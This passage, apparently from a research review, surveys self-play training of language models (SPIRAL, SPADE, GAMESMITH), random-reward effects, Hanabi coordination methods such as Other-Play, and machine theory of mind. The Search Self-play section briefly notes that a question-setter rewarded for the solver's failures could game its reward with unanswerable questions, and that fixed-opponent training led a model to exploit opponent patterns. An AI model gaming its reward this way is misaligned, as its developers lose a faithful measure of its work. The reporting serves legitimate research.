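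For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same model without an opponent, by having it imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model had played against itself. Its average rose to 39.7%, a little over half as much as it had risen with self-play, and doubling the number of games did not raise it further.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
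| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play added only 2.0 and 1.4 points to the scores of the last two models, which had already had further training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions scored about 74% on the same benchmarks before self-play and gained less than two points from it. Competition therefore seems to help most when a model has not yet been trained to use its existing knowledge.

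Ordinary training on mathematics problems with checkable answers raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average benchmark score to 46.0%, slightly higher than self-play did. So a gain of this size does not require an opponent, though most of the benchmarks test mathematics, which the model had practised in this training. Adding self-play afterwards raised the average to about 48%. The experiment did not test the same amount of extra time on mathematics instead, so the last two points may not be due to competition.

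### Opponents that never improve

Liu and colleagues attribute SPIRAL's success to its automatic curriculum, in which the opponent improves as the model does. Throughout training, the model won between 50% and 53% of its games against a slightly older version of itself. To test this explanation, they trained the model on Kuhn poker against fixed opponents. Its benchmark average fell from 34.0% before training to 29.6% after training against Mistral-Small-3 and to 33.4% after training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%.

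The fixed opponents were too strong at first, which was part of the problem. After 16 training steps, the model was winning none of its games against Gemini. If every game scores −1, the running average also falls to −1, every advantage becomes −1 − (−1) = 0, and the model has nothing to learn from. But it was winning 37.5% of its games by step 128 and 62.5% by step 384, so it then had both wins and losses to learn from, and it still finished no better at reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that it was learning to exploit patterns in Gemini's play.

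These runs kept the competition but removed the rising difficulty, so they are evidence that competition alone doesn't improve reasoning. SPIRAL doesn't include the opposite control, in which a model trains alone on puzzles that get harder as it improves. Self-play also lets the model learn from both sides of every game, while playing a fixed opponent lets it learn from only one.

In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) varied the opponent's strength more finely. At first, their model won about 57% of games against random moves, about half against itself, 35% against a weak search program and 5% against a strong one. Training against itself improved its play the most. Games against much weaker or stronger opponents tended to repeat the same few winning sequences of moves.

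They also tried to correct for this by duplicating moves from the games against the weak search program until the numbers of good and bad moves matched those from self-play. The model trained on this data did worse than one trained on the original games. Balancing successes and failures is therefore not enough if the situations are repetitive. But this comparison measured only how well the model played games, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for mathematics.

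### Strategy or fewer illegal moves?

The self-play model won 59.5% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, averaged over the three training games and three new ones, compared with 18.7% for the base model. But an ordinary instruction-trained model of the same family did nearly as well without SPIRAL's training, winning 57.6%. It also had a higher win rate at negotiation than the self-play model, 46.2% to 33.2%.

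One of the new games tests deception. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to identify it. The base model won 49.6% of these games before self-play and 79.9% after self-play on tic-tac-toe alone. Tic-tac-toe involves no conversation or hidden information, so it is very unlikely to have taught the model to lie or detect lies. The instruction-trained model won 75.5%, which suggests that most of the gain came from general skills such as understanding the rules and answering in the required form.

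Other results support this explanation. The base model won less often at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a program choosing moves at random. In a dice game where luck should give even a poor player some wins, it won 0.2% of the time, and tic-tac-toe training raised this to 97.6%. Games in SPIRAL's training initially lasted 1.69 moves on average. Nobody can win at tic-tac-toe before the fifth move, so many of these games probably ended because the model gave an invalid answer. The average rose to 9.55 moves by the end of training.

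Liu and colleagues argue that specific habits of reasoning also transferred from poker to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to label 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. These frequencies can't establish that the habits transferred, since a model could get better at organising its mathematics for other reasons.

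Results on harder versions of the training games are better evidence that self-play taught some strategy. On a 5×5 tic-tac-toe board, in five-card Kuhn poker and in negotiation over eight goods, the self-play model won an average of 36.1% of games, compared with 18.4% for the imitator. The gap was smaller in the original games, at 47.1% to 39.1%. The imitator had also learned to produce valid moves, so knowing the format probably doesn't explain the difference.

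### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when their rewards carry no information, which makes it harder to attribute an improvement to a particular reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained an earlier Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics problems with random rewards. This raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama.

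One explanation is that random rewards strengthen abilities the model already has. The training method limits how far each update can change the probability of an answer, and this limit can favour answers that were already common, such as those that solve problems by writing code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a model trained with random rewards on meaningless text, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Even when the text was meaningless, the instruction could bring out useful behaviour for the random rewards to reinforce.

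The model may also have memorised the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics exam.

SPIRAL is open to this objection because its largest gains were in Qwen base models. Liu and colleagues reply that if any reward were enough, their model should also have improved against an opponent that moved at random, but its performance collapsed. Training against fixed language-model opponents didn't help either. The 8.0-point gain for Octothinker, a Llama-family model, also counts against the objection. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 6.2% to 13.3%, although that is only about two more problems out of 30.

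The reply is good evidence that SPIRAL's result depends on the opponent. But playing against random moves doesn't make the rewards random, because sensible play still wins more often. A more direct test would keep the self-play games but pick each winner with a coin toss. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning to win and how much from practising long answers to prompts about games.

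### Negotiating for a shared score

Changing what the players want is another way to separate competition from self-play. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, did this with Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items. They exchange messages and then each submit a proposal, and if the proposals don't fit together, both get nothing. If a deal is worth *X* to one player and *Y* to the other, the first player's reward is

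*X* + λ*Y*,

and the second player's is *Y* + λ*X*. With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, with λ = 0 each player cares only about its own items, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum. A deal worth 7 and 5 pays both players 12 in the cooperative game, 7 and 5 in the ordinary one, and 2 and −2 in the zero-sum one.

In each of up to ten rounds, Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, then trained it to imitate the games that had scored above average. Its average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative game and from 0.4 to 5.8 in the ordinary one. It also improved when playing with people, where its scores rose from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative game and from 0.8 to 4.9 in the ordinary one.

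In the zero-sum version, the model learned to reach agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4, and it routinely failed to agree with people. The game's design probably explains much of this. A player who would get −2 from a deal does better by refusing it and getting 0, so two sensible players have almost no reason to agree on anything. Liao and colleagues also had to change which games they kept for training because so few had positive scores. The result is therefore weak evidence against competitive training in general, but the cooperative result shows that self-play can work without conflict between the players.

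The model mostly learned to follow the rules and reach agreement. Before training, 6.8% of its games with itself ended in a valid deal. Afterwards, 91.0% did in the cooperative game and 96.4% in the ordinary one. Liao and colleagues found little sign that it had learned negotiating tactics. A model trained to imitate 300 successful games between people scored 4.8 against human players in the ordinary game, almost the same as one trained with ten rounds of self-play. Two rounds of self-play after the imitation raised its score to 5.7.

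### Setting tasks at the edge of a model's ability

In another form of self-play, one copy of a model sets tasks for another copy to solve. The tasks can get harder as the solver improves, and the developer can decide how much the copies' goals conflict.

In Lu, Wen and colleagues' *Search Self-play* (2025), they conflict directly. The question-setter starts with an answer, looks up facts about it with a search tool, and writes a question. Its reward is

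1 − (the solver's success rate),

so it could do best by writing questions with no correct answer, the equivalent of mazes without an exit. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues first give the solver the documents that the setter found, mixed with four irrelevant ones, and discard any question that the solver still gets wrong. Without this check, the average on simpler questions fell from 60.0% to 49.5%, and on questions that require combining several facts from 41.6% to 36.7%.

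Training both roles raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.5% to 49.5%. Training the solver alone raised it to 44.2%, and training the setter alone raised it to 41.7%. The solver that trained alone soon earned about 90% of the available reward, then began to get worse on some benchmarks. This matches SPIRAL's result with fixed opponents, but again, no run made the questions harder without a setter that was rewarded for the solver's failures.

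Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, come closer to the missing comparison. Their designer writes small programs, such as puzzles and simulated physics experiments, along with a hint for each. The solver attempts each task with and without the hint, and part of the designer's reward is

(average score with the hint) − (average score without it).

On one task, the solver averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, a difference of 0.35. As with the maze designer's regret reward, this part of the task designer's reward is close to zero for tasks that are impossible or that the solver has mastered. The rest of the task designer's reward is highest for tasks the solver completes 40–60% of the time. The designer therefore benefits when the solver sometimes fails, but gets little reward if it always fails.

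After training with SPADE, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters averaged 58.3% on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and logic, up from 50.2%. Training on a fixed set of tasks raised the average to 53.0%, whether people or the stronger model GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks. The gain from SPADE also grew with model size, from 5.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 8.1 at 30 billion.

Another run replaced the designer's reward with a measure of how far the solver's score on a task differed from its recent average, in either direction. This gave the designer no consistent incentive to make the solver fail, since it rewarded unusually good scores as much as unusually bad ones. The model still reached 55.9%, about 70% of the full gain. The mild opposition in the original reward might explain the remaining difference, but that reward also identified suitable tasks more accurately because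 it accounted for what the solver could do with help.

The effect of training the designer is less clear. A run without this training ended at 40.5%, well below the untrained model, but that run also lacked the designer's memory of earlier tasks. Removing only the memory gave 53.2%.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed the conflict. They started with two small, untrained networks. One writes short computer programs, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. The first network is rewarded for output that would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. This reward is low for material the learner has mastered and for random numbers, which nobody can learn to predict. Rewarding difficulty instead would fail because the first network could simply produce random numbers.

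The learner got steadily better at predicting text, music, images and speech, none of which it had trained on. Learners given programs from a fixed random source improved much more slowly. Within 512 rounds, the adaptive program-writer also found programs that produce the Fibonacci sequence, whereas Cowsik and colleagues found none in 164 million programs from the fixed source.

Rising difficulty can therefore help without an opponent, and human competition had not shaped the training data. The researchers used text and DNA sequences only to choose settings such as the learning rate. The experiment supports the general principle much more strongly than any claim about advanced reasoning, because the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters and the tests covered only prediction and simple tasks such as reversing a string of symbols.

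### From three games to hundreds

SPIRAL used only three games, so its gains for stronger models might have been modest because the games lacked variety. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by having language models write new games. Twenty-six passed checks that included comparing two independent implementations of the same rules. Together with SPIRAL's three, they gave 336 variants.

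In the first stage of training, a model imitated how a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played these games against itself. In the second stage, the smaller model played against itself. Li and colleagues also trained models on the same amount of text to imitate Qwen3-32B's solutions to mathematics, logic and spatial problems that involved no game. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Imitating non-game solutions | Imitating games | Games, then self-play |
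|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

For the smallest Qwen model, imitation produced 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play added the other 2.4. Across the four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Even these gains depended on a new way of estimating the average score for each game and seat. With SPIRAL's method, self-play on the same games added 0.2 points to the smallest model and slightly lowered the scores of Mistral and GLM.

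Training on a wider variety of games did help. With the same amount of training text, imitating 23 kinds of game instead of four raised the smallest model's average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. About 1,000 recorded games gave most of the benefit, so the range of problems mattered more than the amount of play.

Three of the four models scored 1.7 to 3.3 points higher after training on the games than after training on the non-game problems. The fourth, Mistral, scored 5.8 points lower. The game recordings also needed no human-written answers, which makes it easier for a developer to get more data. But the main comparisons do not include a model that imitated games and then practised non-game problems with checkable answers, so the final gain of up to 2.8 points could come from competition or from more reinforcement learning.

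## What does the cooperative game Hanabi show about modelling other minds?

Most of the games used to train language models through self-play reward a player for beating an opponent. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players share one score. They do well only if each works out what the others know and mean. A system that learns to do this has learned something about other minds without training against an opponent.

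### What a hint implies

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they can see every hand except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses up one of eight tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and under the published rules it scores zero if it loses all three. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to spell out the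 colour and number of all 25 cards it wants to play.

Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. In an example adapted from Bard and colleagues, Maya, Tom and Lena have not yet started the red stack. Tom holds a red 1, which could be played, and a yellow 1, which is useless because the yellow stack already has a 1. Lena holds a blue 1 that could also be played. Maya points to one of Tom's cards and says it is red.

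Tom has learned only that his card is red. But Maya could have used the token to tell Lena about the blue 1, and she had little reason to choose Tom instead unless his red card was worth playing at once. The only red card that can be played now is the 1, so Tom plays his card. He can also consider why Maya named the colour and not the number. Perhaps a hint about his 1s would have included one that can't be played.

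Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Maya tells Lena that one of Lena's cards is a 2. The card is a red 2, but the white stack needs a 2 next, so Lena may assume that her card is white and play it. Tom, who plays before Lena, can see that this would be a mistake. If Maya knows what she is doing, Tom must be holding the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, Lena can then play her red 2, and the team has played two cards using one token. Tom had to work out what Maya expected him to conclude from Lena's false belief.

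Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test of theory of mind partly because people seem to reason about what other players are thinking from their first game. Beginners point out playable cards without being taught to, and confidently play cards when they know only the colour or the number. The paper sets two challenges for AI. In the first, one learning process controls all the players. In the second, the agent joins strangers after seeing ten of their games, which is a much better test of whether it can understand new partners.

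### Learning to read a copy of oneself

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that makes Tom's kind of inference explicitly. All players maintain the same estimate of the hidden cards, based on what everyone can see. When a player acts, the program takes the hands that player might have been looking at and rules out those for which the player's strategy would have chosen a different action.

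Suppose my newest card has a 30% chance of being playable. My partner's strategy gives a red hint for 80% of the hands in which it is playable and for 5% of those in which it isn't. After a red hint, the probability that the card is playable is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87.

The calculation needs the 80% and 5% figures, so the method assumes that each player knows the other's strategy exactly. The players also share the random numbers they use to try out new strategies. In two-player games, the program averaged 24.17 points, or 23.92 if losing all three lives scores zero. It had learned a private code in which a red or yellow hint meant "play your newest card", and its partner played that card more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information came from conventions like this one, and the rest came from the literal content of hints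 and from counting cards.

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the explicit calculation and let a neural network with a memory learn what a partner's actions imply. While learning, an agent has to try random moves, which give its partner no information. If half of my partner's moves were random choices among 20 options, the red hint in the example would raise the probability to 78% instead of 87%. During training, each agent therefore sees both the move its partner made and the move its partner rated highest. After training, the random moves stop, so the two are the same. The best version averaged 24.08 points with two players and 23.01 with five. All players used the same network, so the method assumes that an agent's partners are copies of itself.

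SPARTA, a search method by Lerer and colleagues, improves on such a strategy during the game. As *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) explains, SPARTA tries each possible next move, simulates the rest of the game with everyone following a known strategy, and picks the move with the best average result. Given enough simulations, it can't do worse than the strategy it started from. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists a score of 24.62 for a later, more efficient search with two players. This kind of search also relies on the partner following the known strategy, so it helps players who share a code use it better but doesn't help an outsider understand it.

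### Strangers with the same training

None of these scores came from play with an unfamiliar partner. Bard and colleagues took the ten best agents from separate runs of one learning method, each of which scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, and paired them with each other. Scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of the others. The agents had learned incompatible codes. One used a colour hint to mean that the partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used it to show which card to play. The researchers also tried to pair the agents with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, but it crashed every time because its rules were written on the assumption that nobody would make some of the moves the agents made.

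*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with a smaller game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play will settle on one of the nine, since two copies of an agent can agree on it and earn the full point. But another pair may settle on a different lever, and strangers who pick at random among the nine match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from all the others.

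Their method, Other-Play, trains an agent with copies of itself that see a relabelled version of the game. In Hanabi, the labels are the colours. What one player sees as red may be blue to the other, and the pairing changes from game to game. The agent looks for the strategy π that maximises

the average, over all relabellings φ, of the score when π plays with φ(π).

Five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, and a rule such as "red means play your newest card" fails under most of them. The table shows average two-player scores. During training, some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

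| Training method | With its own copy | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| The same, with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| The same, with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

An agent's score with a copy of itself barely changes from row to row, so it is almost no help in predicting how the agent will do with other partners. Card prediction helped more than Other-Play, although it doesn't involve varied partners. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to rely on what they know about the cards. Other-Play also allows some private codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are rearranged.

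Off-Belief Learning, which several of the same researchers published in 2021, takes a more drastic approach. In its first stage, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been random. Tom would learn from Maya's hint only that his card is red, so no private code can form. The second stage assumes a partner trained in the first, who gives useful literal hints, so the agent can conclude that a hinted card is probably worth playing. Each further stage builds on the one before. Separate training runs go through the same stages and end up with much the same conventions. An agent scores about 24 with a copy of itself and nearly as much with an agent from another run.

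Later work has found simpler or broader remedies. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, for a simple form of training, a large enough reward for acting randomly leads to the same strategy from any starting point. Agents trained this way play as well with strangers as with copies of themselves. The randomness lowers their scores, but removing it after training often recovers the lost points, and this method set a new record for Hanabi agents from separate training runs playing together. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play to a wider class of relabellings.

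The "strangers" in these tests are still very similar to each other. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in programming would disrupt Other-Play in another cooperative game, Yokai. They built 22 versions and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, so the programming differences hardly mattered. But all the agents, unlike human players, had learned through Other-Play.

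### Whether a shared code is theory of mind

A high Hanabi score doesn't require any thought about other minds. HatBot, another hand-written program, gets one with simple arithmetic. In a five-player game, each player holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, so there are eight possible moves, which can be numbered 0 to 7. The hinter works out the best move for each teammate. Suppose these are 3, 5, 0 and 6. The hinter adds them to get 14, divides by 8, and sends the remainder, 6, by choosing among eight kinds of hint. The first teammate can see the other three hands and works out that their numbers are 5, 0 and 6, which add up to 11 and leave a remainder of 3. Subtracting that from 6 gives 3, the teammate's own recommended move.

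With HatBot's strategy, a player can use one hint to tell the other four what to do, and none of them has to work out what the hinter wants or believes. In five-player games, HatBot averages 22.56 points. WTFWThat, a program that uses similar arithmetic to send facts about the cards, averages 24.89 and gets a perfect score in 91.5% of games. Both score higher than every learning agent that Bard and colleagues tested with five players.

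Using a learned code is compatible with understanding other minds, since people also rely on conventions, such as nodding to mean yes. The Bayesian Action Decoder infers what its partner must have seen from what its partner did, which is part of theory of mind as defined here. But it can do this for only one partner, whose strategy it already knows. The main test is how an agent responds when its partner's behaviour doesn't fit the code. A person who keeps getting odd hints will start to wonder what their partner means by them. The agents that failed with strangers kept applying the old code, and they had no way of using the ten sample games that Bard and colleagues recommend.

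Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning make an agent easier to play with by removing arbitrary codes, so there is less to work out about any particular partner. That is a good solution to the coordination problem, but it doesn't teach the agent to figure out a stranger's habits, and the score of 22 with strangers is not evidence that it can.

The lack of a rival also does little to explain the missing skill. A chess program trained against rivals lacks it too, but can rely on an equilibrium strategy. No Hanabi strategy is safe with every partner, so an agent trained with only one kind of partner has no safe strategy to use with other kinds.

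### Partners instead of rivals

Hu and colleagues tested their agents with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without being told anything about either. Both agents played the same shuffled decks, but no person played the same deck twice. In this test, teams kept their points even if they lost all their lives.

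People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so testing it with similar agents greatly overestimated how well it would do with people. Even the Other-Play agent scored only slightly higher than the 15 or so points that an earlier hand-written program, designed for human partners, had averaged in a different study.

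More evidence comes from the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn points together by delivering soup. They mainly need to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. Carroll and colleagues, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), found that self-play agents did very well with their own copies and much worse with people. They then trained a program to imitate recorded human players, and agents that practised with it generally worked better with real people.

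In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to cooperate with people without using recordings of human play. They first trained a set of agents separately through self-play and saved copies from the beginning, middle and end of training. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all of these copies. It did better with people than agents trained through ordinary self-play or with a model that imitated humans, and people preferred it as a partner. Including the less skilled copies was important, much as including past opponents was for AlphaStar.

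Varied partners can therefore give an agent a reason to pay attention to what others are doing, as rivals are supposed to. They may even do this better than rivals, because the reward for modelling a rival can vanish near equilibrium, while a cook who may be working with a beginner or an expert always gains from noticing which. But partners don't look for an agent's weaknesses, so training with them is unlikely to produce the robustness that KataGo lacked.

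The variety among training partners also has to be of the right kind. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents on Hanabi, but this did not raise the agents' scores with partners they had not trained with. The Overcooked agents may have had an easier task, since a cook can see where the other is going, while a Hanabi player has to interpret hints that can mean many different things.

Testing with people is slow, which has held this research back. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), which Dizdarević and colleagues published in 2025, replaces human partners with programs trained to play Hanabi like people. It releases only 3,079 human games, so developers can't just copy human play from a large collection. These programs still miss part of the human game. Bard and colleagues note that people pick up cues from a partner's eye movements and hesitation, and *Proceedings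 of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) cites a study that attributes people's superiority at Hanabi partly to handling the physical cards and negotiating the rules.

### Language models as teammates

A language model is trained on text about many kinds of people before it plays its first game, so it doesn't have to invent a code from nothing. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five. Each model played 40 games with its own copies under each of two main prompts. The "Watson" prompt describes the current state of the game, including the hints each player has received. The "Sherlock" prompt adds strategy advice, asks the model to estimate probabilities, and lists every colour and number that each card could still be. In a third setting, "Mycroft", four of the best models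 had to track these possibilities in their own notes.

Models that reason at length before answering generally averaged above 13 points, and the others below 10. The best averaged roughly 15 to 18, depending on the number of players. Under the Sherlock prompt, xAI's Grok-3-mini scored 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four. For comparison, Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 games that people had logged on a board game website. Experienced players typically scored between 18 and 23, which put the best models at about the lowest quarter of the human range. People choose which games to log, so the human scores may overstate how well people usually play.

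When the models had to keep their own notes, OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, Grok-3-mini 2.1 lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each about 3.7 lower. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from memory rather than from understanding teammates. But the models still scored below good human players when the game software kept the notes for them. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so these scores are probably well below what language models can do at the end of 2026.

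The models coped better with unfamiliar partners than specialised agents had. In the Mycroft setting, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Replacing one o4-mini with a Grok-3-mini, which took one turn in five, added about 1.7 points. This was the only pair of models tested. Both had presumably learned similar conventions from human writing, which would make them less unfamiliar to each other than they seem. Teams at this level may also use so few subtle signals that there is little to misunderstand.

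Sudhakar and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in R3D2, a specialised agent that reads the game as text and can play with any number of teammates. Ramesh and colleagues report that it scores at least 20 when playing with copies of itself in games of two to four players, and about 18 with five. It is stronger than the language models they tested but weaker than the best two-player specialists.

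*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined more directly how models interpret their partners' hints. Whenever a model gave a hint, it had to state its reason and predict how the recipient would interpret it. The recipient had to say what it thought the hint meant. Another language model then graded the answers. The first-order score measures how well the recipient understood the hinter's reason, and the second-order score measures how well the hinter predicted the recipient's interpretation.

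All 14 models did better on first-order inference than on second-order. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 out of 100 on first-order inference and 68 on second-order. First-order scores also correlated more strongly with success in the game (0.76 compared with 0.58), but with only 14 models that difference could easily be chance. Both correlations may also arise simply because more capable models are better at everything. Understanding a hint was not enough to play well. DeepSeek-R1 had the best game score, but it was only 30 out of 100, equivalent to 7.5 points out of 25. It did far better in Ramesh and colleagues' tests, so game scores depend heavily on the set-up.

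### Learning from another model's ratings

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Imitating games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score under the Sherlock prompt by about 21%. Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model chose moves in positions from only 160 recorded games, and its reward for each move was the rating o3 had given that move. Its average score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 under the Sherlock prompt and from 1.7 to 8.3 in the Mycroft setting, about three points below o4-mini in each case.

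This is the cooperative counterpart of learning chess from Stockfish's evaluations. The small model trained without an opponent or a live partner. It learned to cooperate from the move evaluations of another system, which had learned from human writing. The result counts against the narrow claim that a learner must interact with other agents to get better at working with them, but 12.3 points is still a modest score.

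Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first run | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group guessing game, second run | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| Questions about events in very long texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following precise instructions | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics exam | 48.7% | 50.0% |

In the guessing game, ten copies of the model each name a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The copies can't see each other's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 5 too high and all ten reduce their numbers by 5, the total falls by 50 and is now 45 too low. A good player therefore has to allow for how the others will react to the same feedback, which is a simple form of strategic foresight. The gain was similar in both runs of 200 games, so it is unlikely to be luck.

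It is less clear that practice at cooperation produced the improvement. The training also rewarded careful reasoning over long, structured descriptions, which would help with the long texts and perhaps with the guessing game. Training the same model on o3's ratings of moves in a single-player puzzle such as Sokoban would help separate the two explanations.

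## Does theory of mind appear in AI systems not trained against rivals?

Hanabi agents learn about other minds by playing with partners. A learner can also do this without partners, by watching agents that neither help nor hinder it.

### Learning by watching

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the behavior of other agents. ToMnet was given recordings of an agent moving around small grid mazes, then predicted what that agent would do in a new maze. It never acted in the mazes itself. The agents had also learned alone, by reinforcement learning in mazes with no other agents.

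In the experiment on false beliefs, each agent had to step on a marked square before collecting its favourite of four objects, and it could see only the 5-by-5 area around it. One time in ten, the objects swapped places when the agent reached the marked square. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it headed back to where it had last seen its favourite. ToMnet observed the whole maze, including the objects' true positions.

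In a maze version of the test with Anna's keys, ToMnet predicted that an agent would change course after a swap it could see, and return to the old place after one it couldn't. ToMnet learned a blurrier limit to the agent's vision than the real one, so it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps. But it made much the same predictions when its training had included no swaps, so it can't have memorised how agents behave after one. It had more likely learned that agents act on what they have seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the network's design as very straightforward, and conclude that this kind of theory of mind can arise simply from observing competent agents.

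ToMnet was trained without an opponent, on data that no competitors produced. It is therefore evidence against even the wide form of the necessity claim, but only for predicting where an agent with a false belief will go, which is a small part of theory of mind. ToMnet also did not have to use its predictions to make decisions. A later test of a successor, ToMnet-N, gave weaker evidence. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* attributes that network's success mostly to patterns in its training data, and about 10% of that data consisted of false-belief scenarios. This objection has less force against the original network, which also passed when trained without any swaps.

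Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, looked for similar knowledge in agents trained to cooperate. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. A linear probe on the activations of one agent's network predicted which landmark another agent would reach with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The same probe did worse on the raw observations, so the network represented its partners' goals more explicitly than its input did.

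The agents still failed with unfamiliar partners, as the Hanabi agents did. In one training run, an agent almost always took the third landmark. Matiisen and colleagues paired it with two programs that each went straight to a fixed landmark. When the programs left the third landmark free, the team covered all three in 78% of episodes. When they left one of the others free, the team succeeded in only 5% or 2% of episodes, depending on the landmark. Shuffling the order in which agents appeared in each other's input during training made them much more consistent. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that probes can also identify characters' beliefs from a language model's internal activity.

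### The argument over false-belief tests

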